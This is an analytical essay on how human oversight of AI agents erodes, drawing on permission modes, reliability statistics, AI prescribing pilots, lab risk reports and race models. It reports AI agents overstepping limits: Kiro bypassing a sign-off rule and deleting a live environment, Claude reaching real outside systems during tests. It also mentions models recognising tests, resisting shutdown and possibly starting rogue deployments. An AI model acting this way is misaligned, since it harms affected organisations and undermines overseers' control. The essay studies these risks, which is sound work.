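Anthropic made its automatic checker the default in stages. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the checker as an optional preview on 24 March, and Anthropic opened it to all users on 10 July. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the main individual and team plans. On 22 October Anthropic announced that most Claude apps would follow the next week. The current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, lists it as the normal starting mode for terminal sessions, no longer only on certain plans. The manual approval setting is still named "default", but the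 documentation now recommends it for "sensitive work, unfamiliar code".

Anthropic says it made the change largely because users were already approving nearly everything or turning the prompts off. It replaced a check that many people no longer performed with one that worked better in its tests. For users who had bypassed all checks, the new mode is stricter if they accept it, and it ignores their broadest permission rules. But anyone who did read the prompts now has to change a setting to get them back. A new user starts with fewer prompts than most people with hundreds of sessions saw in February, and hasn't learned from experience when the agent tends to go wrong.

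Anthropic made this decision deliberately, based on evidence, so for the company it is not strictly drift. For users who keep the default, it has the same effect as drift, because the agent may do more even though they never decided that it should. The change may also lead to further drift, because Anthropic promotes the new mode as a way to leave agents running for hours on large tasks, and people who do so will get used to that as well.

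In other designs, the agent adjusts its own autonomy. *Hedwig* (Shukla, 2026) presents a coding agent that sets its level of autonomy based on the user's past approvals, rejections and corrections. Users don't have to configure rules, and a rejection can make the agent more cautious. But if a user approves requests out of fatigue, the agent may learn to stop asking.

### Why it can be rational to stop checking

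People do not have to be lazy for drift to occur. Suppose an agent's mistakes cost $500 each, a review costs $2 and catches every mistake, and the clerk has no idea at first how reliable the agent is. She therefore treats every failure rate p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which is called an even prior. At a failure rate of p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Seeing n clean runs makes low failure rates more plausible, and the rate she should now expect is

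∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2),

where both integrals run from 0 to 1.

The expected failure rate is one in two before the first run, one in ten after eight clean runs and one in 250 after 248. After n clean runs, a review is worth $500/(n + 2) on average. At 248 runs that equals the $2 a review costs, and beyond that the clerk saves money by no longer reviewing. An agent that makes 200 payments a day reaches this point on its second day. Starting with more trust makes little difference, since a clerk who begins as though she had already seen eight clean runs stops after 240 instead of 248.

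In this model, a failure can also make reviews worthwhile again. If the agent fails on run 249, the expected failure rate rises to 2/251. A review is then worth almost $4, and reviews stay worth their cost for roughly another 250 runs.

This reasoning no longer holds when the job changes. Clean payments to known suppliers are little evidence of how well an AI will handle payments in a foreign currency, so the count of clean runs should restart close to zero for the new task. If a mistake can now cost $5,000, reviews remain worthwhile for 2,498 clean runs, and ruling out a rare disaster takes far longer. In the drift loop, people instead carry the old count over to the harder task.

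### Failures that nobody notices

A more serious problem is that the clerk counts a run as clean whenever she does not notice a failure. Suppose the agent fails in 2% of runs, or 20 in 1,000. If she notices 90% of the failures, she sees 18. If her attention slips and she notices 14%, about the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused, she sees about three. The failure rate she observes has fallen from 1.8% to 0.28%, although the agent is exactly as unreliable as before. She may conclude that it has improved and check even less.

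To correct for this, she has to multiply the number of clean runs by the share of failures she would have noticed. If that share is d and the number of runs, n, is large, she should expect a failure rate of about 1/(d(n + 2)).

| Runs with no noticed failure | Expected failure rate if she notices every failure | Value of a perfect review | Expected failure rate if she notices 14% | Value of a perfect review |
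|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 2.0% | $10 | 14% | $71 |
| 98 | 1.0% | $5 | 7.1% | $36 |
| 248 | 0.4% | $2 | 2.9% | $14 |
| 498 | 0.2% | $1 | 1.4% | $7 |

After 248 apparently clean runs, a careful review would still be worth about $14 to a company with an inattentive clerk. Its value would fall to $2 only after nearly 1,800 such runs. The clerk's own reviews catch only 14% of failures, so they are worth about $2 each. It is reasonable to drop them, but wrong to conclude that careful reviews aren't worth having either.

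Once she stops reviewing the agent's work, she learns only of failures that come to light without her checking. Suppliers will complain if the agent underpays them, but they may keep quiet if it overpays. If they do, the record will understate overpayments, which are the mistakes that cost the company most.

### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

Experts can drift in the same way even when they see the warning signs, as the sociologist Diane Vaughan described in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in a booster rocket, and hot gas had leaked through.

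Engineers first found heat damage to an O-ring after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. The design did not allow for any. They investigated, concluded that the joint had enough margin to be safe, and classified the damage as an acceptable risk. More damage appeared on later flights, some of it worse, but the shuttles kept returning safely, and the engineers came to accept what they would once have treated as a reason to stop. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance".

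Vaughan found that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, but their idea of an acceptable risk had changed. The popular explanation had been that they knowingly broke the rules under pressure. On the night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in such cold weather. They could not meet the standard of proof that NASA's managers expected, and their own managers overruled them. After years of successful flights, people who wanted to stop a launch in effect had to prove that it was unsafe. An employee who wants to restore checks on an agent that has apparently worked well for a year may face a similar burden.

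The 24 safe flights before Challenger were also weak evidence of safety. By the formula for clean runs, they justified expecting one failure in every 26 flights.

The comparison with agents has limits, because NASA's engineers examined the damage after each flight and argued about it in formal reviews, whereas the clerk may never see the agent's mistakes. People need better detection to catch failures they would otherwise miss. If they notice failures but excuse them, they need a written limit set beforehand, so that exceeding it requires an explicit decision.

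### Permissions that outlive their purpose

An agent's autonomy can also grow without anyone loosening a rule, because an old permission can apply to new work. In 44 of the incidents that Wang and colleagues classified, permissions or decisions that people had delegated for one purpose gradually extended to others.

In December 2025, an engineer at AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, had Amazon's coding agent Kiro fix a bug. Kiro inherited the engineer's elevated access, which was appropriate for the engineer's job, but nobody had decided that an agent should have it. That access let Kiro bypass the rule that two people must sign off on changes to live systems. Kiro's fix was to delete and recreate the environment, which took a service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. This was at least the second such disruption within months, and the company tightened its review requirements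 only afterwards.

In another case, Microsoft's Copilot assistant kept returning material from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had made them private. Wang and colleagues worked from public reports, so their counts do not show how common such failures are. But they conclude that a long period without incidents is a poor safeguard, partly because permissions can outlast the conditions that justified them.

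Researchers have paid little attention to taking permissions back. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep information from one task to the next, found that only 72 dealt with authority. It found mechanisms to grant and check permissions, but almost none to revoke them during use or let them expire. Simpler agents avoid the problem because their permissions reset after each task.

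### Permissions that lapse unless renewed

Several researchers propose a similar reset for persistent agents. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes an agent that starts with a small baseline of authority and acquires more when a task requires it, within bounds set by its owner. The extra authority ends when its lease expires, when the agent gives it up or when a budget runs out. If the agent keeps needing more for legitimate work, its owner can approve a higher baseline. In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026), a lease can also cover a fixed number of actions. This limit suits a fast agent better than an expiry date, because the agent may make thousands of payments in a month.

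For the invoice agent, permission to pay small bills without asking might lapse after 1,000 payments. Such a lease helps most when everyone is busy and nobody thinks about the agent's limits, because the agent goes back to asking instead of keeping all the freedom it has gained, as it would with a standing permission.

A change in circumstances can justify ending a permission early. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives the example of a trading agent tested only in normal markets. If a severe disruption hits, the test results no longer apply, so the system reduces the agent's trading limits or requires human approval, even though the agent hasn't changed. The agent's authority can grow again when new evidence supports it, but never above a ceiling set by the person responsible. By the same principle, the count of clean runs would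 restart when the invoice agent moves to foreign suppliers.

Little practical evidence supports these proposals so far. Shajari tested the design only in simulated trading. The number of renewals could also defeat their purpose. A company with 20 permissions on monthly leases would have to make 240 renewal decisions a year. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that asking too often causes fatigue and leads people to grant broad permissions that the system remembers, while asking too rarely leaves outdated authority in place. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) would therefore allow standing permissions for routine, reversible work and adjust permissions to the risk in areas such as healthcare.

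People would probably approve a one-click renewal without much thought, as they do other permission prompts. A renewal would be more useful if it required a careful check of past work, preferably by someone other than the usual reviewer, since Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and auditing long runs of approvals. If the invoice agent fails in 2% of runs, a reviewer who notices 90% of failures has about an 84% chance of finding at least one in a random sample of 100 payments, compared with about 24% for a reviewer who notices 14%. At $2 a payment, the careful check would cost $200 per lease, while the 20 failures expected in 1,000 payments would cost $10,000.

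## What a good track record can justify

When an agent's permission expires, someone has to decide whether its record justifies renewing or extending the permission. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) endorse basing such decisions on an agent's record. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of AI companies and government safety institutes. In a companion report on agents, they recommend relaxing approval requirements for agents that demonstrate reliability, so that greater autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". They mention a scheme from Amazon's cloud business in which agents start under mandatory human oversight and automatically lose some autonomy after a security incident.

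They do not say how much reliability an agent has to demonstrate. Ten successful jobs are some evidence of reliability, and ten million are stronger evidence. Whether either is enough depends on how much harm a failure would do and on which failure rates the record rules out.

### The rule of three

Suppose an agent fails at an unknown rate p, and its success on one job has no bearing on the next. The chance of n jobs in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find out how high p could plausibly be, we can ask at what failure rate a clean record of this length would be a one-in-twenty fluke:

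(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

By the statistical rule of three, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence after n independent trials without a failure. A hundred jobs without a failure give an upper limit of 3%, and a thousand give 0.3%. The invoice clerk's estimate of 1/(n + 2) was a best guess from the same kind of record. The upper limit is about three times as high because it allows for the possibility that the record was partly luck.

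One failure raises the ceiling to about 4.7/n, and a second raises it to about 6.3/n. An agent that fails once therefore needs a record more than 50% longer to reach the ceiling it would have had without the failure.

The 5% chance of a fluke matters more when a company tests many agents. If it tests 100 agents that each fail in 3% of jobs, about five will complete 100 jobs without failing. Those five will look like the best of the group, and the company will probably give them more autonomy.

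### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults who have not visited a doctor. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. In the next stage, which runs to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews them afterwards. After that, doctors check a weekly sample. The company gives a somewhat different account in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), with two doctors approving each of the first prescriptions and a 10% sample each month in the last stage, plus a review of every case with a side effect.

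If the doctors found no errors, the rule of three would put the error rate below 3% after 100 patients and below 0.6% after 500. But Nolla's conditions for moving to the next stage require only 95% agreement with doctors, along with no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The system could therefore advance even if doctors disputed its prescriptions for five of the first 100 patients, which would put the upper limit on its rate of disputed prescriptions at about 10%. With 25 disputes in 500, the limit would still be about 7%. Some disputes will be matters of preference, since two good dermatologists may choose different creams.

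The condition on serious adverse events does require a clean record, but 500 patients are too few to rule out uncommon ones. A system that seriously harmed one patient in 1,000 would have about a 61% chance of treating 500 patients without seriously harming any.

This may still be enough evidence to let the system prescribe acne cream. It can only choose from preapproved treatments, and it cannot prescribe pills or treat severe acne. A mistake would likely mean irritated skin or a few wasted weeks, and the patient can stop using the cream and message a doctor. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) permits the company to provide only the services in its proposal, for 12 months. Any change needs the written agreement of all parties, so a good record with creams does not by itself allow the company to prescribe something riskier.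 The company also cannot make patients waive its liability for harm.

An earlier pilot in Utah is a reason to trust a pilot's results more than figures from before it. The state let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports that a state spokesperson cited company data in which the system agreed with doctors in more than 99% of cases. In the pilot's first five months, reviewing doctors agreed with only 91% of the renewals the system recommended, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, and the later one comes from a small sample that Doctronic's own doctors reviewed. Still, Nolla's claim that clinicians agree with more than 96% of its system's recommendations deserves similar caution.

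Doctronic's system can renew 192 drugs for conditions such as hypertension, diabetes and depression, where a mistake could do more harm than one involving an acne cream. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a longer trial period, in which doctors review the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. If all 1,250 were free of errors, the ceiling on the error rate would be 0.24% for the drugs as a group. If the patients were spread evenly over the 192 drugs, each drug would have only six or seven trials.

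The same failure rate matters far more when a single failure is a catastrophe. Suppose a bad acne prescription costs $100 on average to correct. At a failure rate of 0.6%, the expected loss is 60 cents per patient. If a failure instead cost $10 billion, the expected loss would be $60 million per use. The system would need 50 billion uses without a failure to bring the ceiling on the expected loss back down to 60 cents.

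### Failures too rare to test for

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. The usual standard for an airliner's critical systems is no more than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this standard takes three billion hours without such a failure, or about 342,000 years.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued that if people know only that a program has run for some period without failing, they should give it only about even odds of running for the same period again. A year without a failure is thus modest support for expecting another year, and almost none for expecting a thousand. They concluded that adding other evidence, such as good engineering practice and analysis of a program's structure, helps, but not enough to establish the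 dependability that the most critical systems need.

Two NASA engineers, Ricky Butler and George Finelli, considered ways around the problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Testing many copies at once is too slow, since even 10,000 copies would need 34 years to accumulate three billion hours. Separate teams could also write several versions of a program, which engineers could check against each other. If two versions each fail once in 10,000 runs and their failures are independent, they fail together only once in 100 million runs. But in experiments, separately written versions had failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict. If two versions share a tenth of their failures, they fail together about once in 100,000 runs, a thousand times as often. Butler and Finelli pointed out that engineers would have to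 demonstrate that the failures are independent, which takes as much testing as demonstrating the reliability directly.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND applied the same reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no deadlier, developers would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If deaths occurred, measuring the rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet.

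| Record without a failure | Ceiling on the failure rate | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 acne patients | 3 in 100 | At least 4 weeks |
| 500 acne patients | 6 in 1,000 | At least 12 weeks |
| 275 million miles | 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 12.5 years with 100 cars |
| 3 billion flight hours | 1 catastrophe per billion hours | 34 years with 10,000 copies |

### Driverless cars on the road

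Driverless cars have since built up a substantial record, because companies put far more than 100 of them on the road. Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reported that its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. By its own analysis, they had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries, and about 80% fewer with any injury, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities.

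This is good evidence about injuries, because human drivers cause enough of them for a meaningful comparison, but much weaker evidence about deaths. At the rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused only one or two deaths over that distance. Even if Waymo's cars had caused none, the ceiling on their death rate would have been 2.4 per 100 million miles, more than twice the human rate.

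Waymo could learn from experience for several reasons. Its cars do one job, and it introduced them city by city, at first with people in the driver's seat who could take over. Crashes are hard to overlook, and American regulators require companies to report them. A crash also harms a limited number of people, so a company can learn from it and improve its software. Kalra and Paddock had argued that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before selling rides, and most of Waymo's evidence came from the public using the service. Collecting evidence this way was acceptable only because no single failure could be very large.

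### Why the method works less well for general AI

The rule of three assumes independent trials of an unchanged system, under the same conditions in which people will later use it. Driverless taxis come fairly close to meeting these assumptions, but agents built on general-purpose models often do not.

Suppose the invoice agent has paid ten suppliers 1,000 times each without a mistake, and that its mistakes depend on how a supplier lays out its invoices. The company has 10,000 clean payments but only ten independent tests. This record is excellent evidence about how the agent will handle those ten suppliers. But the ceiling on the share of new suppliers whose invoices the agent gets wrong is 26%, not the 0.03% that 10,000 independent tests would give.

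Copies of a model create the same problem on a larger scale. Unlike a thousand bookkeepers, a thousand copies of one model all have the same weaknesses, so running more copies adds less evidence than the same number of independent trials would. Losses can also come all at once, because a fraudulent invoice that gets past one copy will probably get past the others, perhaps before anyone notices the first loss. Bengio and colleagues warn that agents can fail together when they share components, and that individually safe agents may be unsafe as a group.

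Models also don't stay in use long enough to show that disasters are very rare. At 200 payments a day, the invoice agent makes 15,000 in 75 days, which is about the time between the releases of Claude Opus 4.6 and the model before it. A clean record of that length puts the ceiling on the failure rate at 0.02%, which is good enough for small payments. Showing that a disaster happens in fewer than one payment in a million would take 41 years of work by one unchanged agent without a disaster. If the company switches to a newer model, its record is for a system it no longer uses. It could apply that record to the new model if it knew that the new model was at least as reliable, but it was using the record to judge reliability in the first place.

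Even if the model stays the same, the task may change, as with the move to foreign currencies. An agent that keeps information between sessions may also change as it works, so Bengio and colleagues want people to reassess agents during use as well as before release.

Developers can run millions of simulated trials quickly, but those trials show only how a model behaves in simulations, which it may recognise as tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that experience with the company's earlier models makes severe, hidden misalignment unlikely in its current ones. It also concedes that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models get larger. If either is true, experience with earlier models is a worse guide to the next one.

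A record can also look clean because nobody has searched it properly. In July 2026, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given the models access. The scan missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found only while collecting transcripts for METR. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

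Counting four incidents against all 481 million transcripts understates the failure rate, because most of those transcripts were not trials of this kind of failure. A model needs internet access to break into anyone's systems, and the first stage of the scan flagged only 9.2 million transcripts for signs of it. A safeguard's record can also look better than it should. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the report, notes that a gap in Anthropic's screening for chemical and biological misuse lasted eleven months before the company noticed it.

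Better records would solve some of these problems, but not for failures that people cannot survive or undo. If an AI system permanently took control away from people, its record would show no such failure until it happened, and by then nobody could use that failure to correct the estimate. A formal proof would not depend on repeated trials, but nobody has one for a modern AI model. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months.

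### Models that are safe because they are limited

Anthropic nevertheless has to judge this risk for each new model. In its August report, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July, but they thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

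The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They described their review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

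Their reason for agreeing with Anthropic matters a great deal for earned autonomy. Suppose the invoice agent has never emptied the company's tax reserve because it doesn't have the password. Its spotless record is no evidence of what it would do with the password. Likewise, if a model has caused no catastrophe because it was unable to, its record is a poor reason to trust a more capable successor. Waymo's record is better evidence because its cars had many opportunities to hit someone and rarely did.

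METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that Claude Opus 4 posed little risk, based on experience with earlier models and on Opus 4's limited abilities. Limited abilities now offer much less reassurance. METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026, and its *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents working inside AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs autonomously without people knowing.

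METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates research. This review carries more weight than the October one because Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data. The models' remaining limits are also getting harder to measure. As ai.rud.is notes, Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability have saturated, meaning models score too close to the maximum for the tests to show how much they are improving.

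A developer that can no longer rely on such limits could keep its strongest models for internal use. This would protect the public from some misuse and mistakes, but the agents that METR thought could start a rogue deployment were already working inside AI companies. The developer would also hold nearly all the evidence about how its most powerful systems behave, unless it gave outside evaluators the kind of access METR had for its November review.

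## How institutions can keep their authority and lose control

When developers hold most of the evidence about their strongest systems, a government may have the legal right to overrule them and still not know when it should. Economists have studied this problem in human organisations. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. For example, shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, but top executives may dominate the board and often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose.

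### The right to decide and the ability to decide

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior can always overrule a subordinate's proposal, but she does so only if she knows enough to see a better option. Otherwise she approves it, because an option picked blindly would probably be worse. The subordinate then makes the decision in practice, though the superior still has the formal right to make it.

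Suppose a housing ministry uses an AI system to draft decisions on which towns receive building grants, and the minister signs them. The best possible decision is worth 100 to the ministry. The system's aims differ slightly from the ministry's, so its drafts are worth 80 on average. In a share E of cases, officials study the file closely enough to find the best decision themselves, and in the rest the minister signs the draft. The average decision is worth

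100E + 80(1 − E) = 80 + 20E.

Decisions are worth 90 on average if officials study half the files, and 81 if they study one in twenty. The ministry's share of the real decisions falls from 50% to 5%, but the quality of decisions falls by only a tenth, and the savings on salaries may be worth more than that. Anyone who looked only at the results would hardly notice how much less the ministry was deciding.

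The share of files the ministry studies matters much more if the system's aims move further from the ministry's. Suppose a new version produces drafts worth only 40. A ministry that studies half the files still averages 70, but one that studies one in twenty averages 43. The minister in the model keeps signing because a draft worth 40 is better than making no decision, which is worth nothing, or guessing blindly, which could do serious harm.

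Aghion and Tirole list several conditions that give subordinates more effective authority, including overloaded superiors, urgent decisions, and a requirement that several superiors agree before intervening. A system that drafts hundreds of decisions a day easily overloads the people above it. With human staff, the institution gets some benefit from this loss of control, because subordinates work harder on proposals when they expect fewer of them to be overruled. Software doesn't need that encouragement, so the institution benefits less.

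Offering the minister a choice of drafts does not solve the problem, because she does not decide which drafts she sees. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) points out that a system can gain effective authority by selecting the options and describing the trade-offs between them, even if managers still sign off.

The people who configure the system may also gain power. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) argues that AI agents do not seek authority for its own sake, and that the important power moves to whoever designs and configures them. If a contractor decides how much weight the grant system gives to local unemployment, the contractor is making housing policy. The claim about agents is too confident, since some models have resisted shutdown in experiments, but the contractor is making policy whether or not agents seek authority.

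At first, the ministry can take the work back from the system because its experienced officials know how to write a grant decision and correct the worst drafts. Then they retire, and the ministry hires no juniors to learn the job because the system does it. Ten years later, the minister can still reject a draft, but she has to ask the same system for another one. Of the four conditions of control, she still meets the one about setting goals, but her ministry can no longer pursue those goals without the system.

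### Why competitors give up restraint

A ministry can choose to pay for expertise that it seldom uses. A company with competitors may find this harder.

Suppose two insurers each earn £10 million a year while their staff approve every large claim. If one drops the approvals and lets its AI agents settle claims alone, it can cut prices and take £5 million a year in profit from its rival. Its agents' mistakes cost it £3 million a year, and they cost the rival £2 million by reducing public trust in insurers. The table gives each company's yearly profit in millions of pounds, with the first company's profit first.

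| | Second company keeps approvals | Second company drops approvals |
|---|---|---|
| First company keeps approvals | 10, 10 | 3, 12 |
| First company drops approvals | 12, 3 | 5, 5 |

A company earns £2 million more by dropping approvals, whatever its rival does. Both therefore drop them and earn £5 million each, half what they would have earned if both had kept them. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even when neither company is reckless or misjudges the risk.

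A fine of more than £2 million a year would make restraint the better choice for both companies. Restraint can also last without a fine if the companies expect to compete for many years. The first to drop approvals gains £2 million in the first year, but once its rival follows, it earns £5 million a year less than it would have under mutual restraint. This deters a company only if its rival would notice, but outsiders cannot see an agent's permissions. The dilemma also disappears if a company's own mistakes cost it more than £5 million, because dropping approvals then doesn't pay.

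*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes how this pressure might spread through an economy. In its hypothetical story, companies gradually stop checking their AI systems, then give them vaguer goals, access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies that hold back lose to their competitors. Competition is an extra cause of autonomy drift here, because even a manager who wants to restore the checks has to consider what rivals are doing.

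### Racing to be first

AI developers also compete to reach the next major advance first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which n teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams, so when e is 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

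Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. However, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain equals the loss when

s × e/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en).

The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. It rises with the number of teams (n) and their enmity (e). It falls as µ rises, because a team then gains less by cutting corners. The table shows the risk when enmity is at its highest (e = 1).

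| Importance of capability (µ) | Teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge increases the risk in every row. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to cut corners, and so do two teams that discover they are almost level. But the effect of making every team's capability public depends on enmity (e). With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 0.5, the risk is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if both capabilities are public.

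Armstrong and colleagues assume that the smallest lead guarantees victory. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft by Emery, Park and Trager (2022), lets luck affect who wins as well. Unless a small lead made victory very likely, they found that two teams were often safer if they could see each other's capabilities than if each knew only its own, because teams that discovered a wide gap competed less. They also found the race more dangerous if the loser's AI can cause a disaster too, since losers tend to have taken fewer precautions.

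Real competition between AI developers seems closer to the version with luck, because developers keep overtaking one another and a company that falls slightly behind can catch up. In both models, only knowledge about capability can do harm, so neither model is an argument against letting rivals or inspectors examine a company's safeguards.

### A slowdown in court

Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing the risk by building trust, merging teams or agreeing on limits, but competitors who agree to hold back may break antitrust law. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together and improve safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in a California federal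 court on behalf of all paying subscribers.

According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that the companies illegally agreed to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this reduces the value of a subscription. The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer says that AI could kill everyone if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control safety.

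The court must decide whether public statements of support amount to an agreement. Amodei had foreseen the problem and suggested that the government issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. President Trump rejected the executives' calls for regulation, but he signed a voluntary accord with leading AI companies later that month.

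Lawyers and policy groups had already proposed ways to protect cooperation on safety. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, suggests that Congress create a safe harbour modelled on the exemption for sharing cybersecurity information. Alternatively, the antitrust agencies could announce that they will weigh the benefits and harms of good-faith safety research instead of treating it as automatically illegal. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked for similar safe harbours after the agencies invited comments in February on business collaborations.

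These proposals would make it legally safer for companies to share test methods and warnings. They would not clearly cover an agreement to slow down, because antitrust law exists to stop companies from agreeing to give customers less. A legal limit on all developers would avoid the antitrust problem and work like the fine in the insurers' game. It would also come from a government that answers to voters, though governments may not always have reason to do so.

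### What institutions need from people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions' reason to serve people could weaken. People influence institutions deliberately, by voting, buying, striking and protesting. But institutions also serve people because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and cooperate. It is easy to underestimate how much this need matters, because every large society so far has depended on people in these ways.

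In the economy, most people have money to spend because somebody pays for their work. Kulveit and colleagues note that wages have made up about 60% of American national output for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI systems can do most work more cheaply, companies that keep human staff lose business to those that don't. Employers and young people also stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, which makes human workers even less competitive. As wages fall, households have less to spend, and companies may earn more by serving businesses run by AI. People might stay comfortable through investments or state payments but lose their influence over what the economy produces. In the worst case, they could no longer afford land, energy or food.

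A state that depends on taxes from workers has a reason to keep them educated and productive. It also needs soldiers and police, who can refuse orders, and officials, who can apply harsh laws leniently. If taxes come mainly from AI companies and machines do the policing and paperwork, the government loses less by ignoring its citizens. It could still hold elections, but it would find protests easier to predict and prevent. Politicians might also rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass and what the existing ones mean.

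Culture has depended on people too, because only people could spread ideas. Beliefs that badly harmed a community tended to disappear when that community lost out to others. If AI systems write, select and pass on much of what people read, harmful ideas can survive without that check. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of "Sydney", a volatile persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became part of later models' training data, and a few prompts can now make models from other companies behave similarly.

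Kulveit and colleagues argue that one institution may not be able to correct another. If the state taxed AI companies and gave everyone an income, for instance, citizens would depend on the state for money, but the state would no longer depend on them for taxes. Companies that profit from replacing workers would also have more money for lobbying.

People as a whole could lose influence even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, so Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems is not enough. They also say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping this loss of influence.

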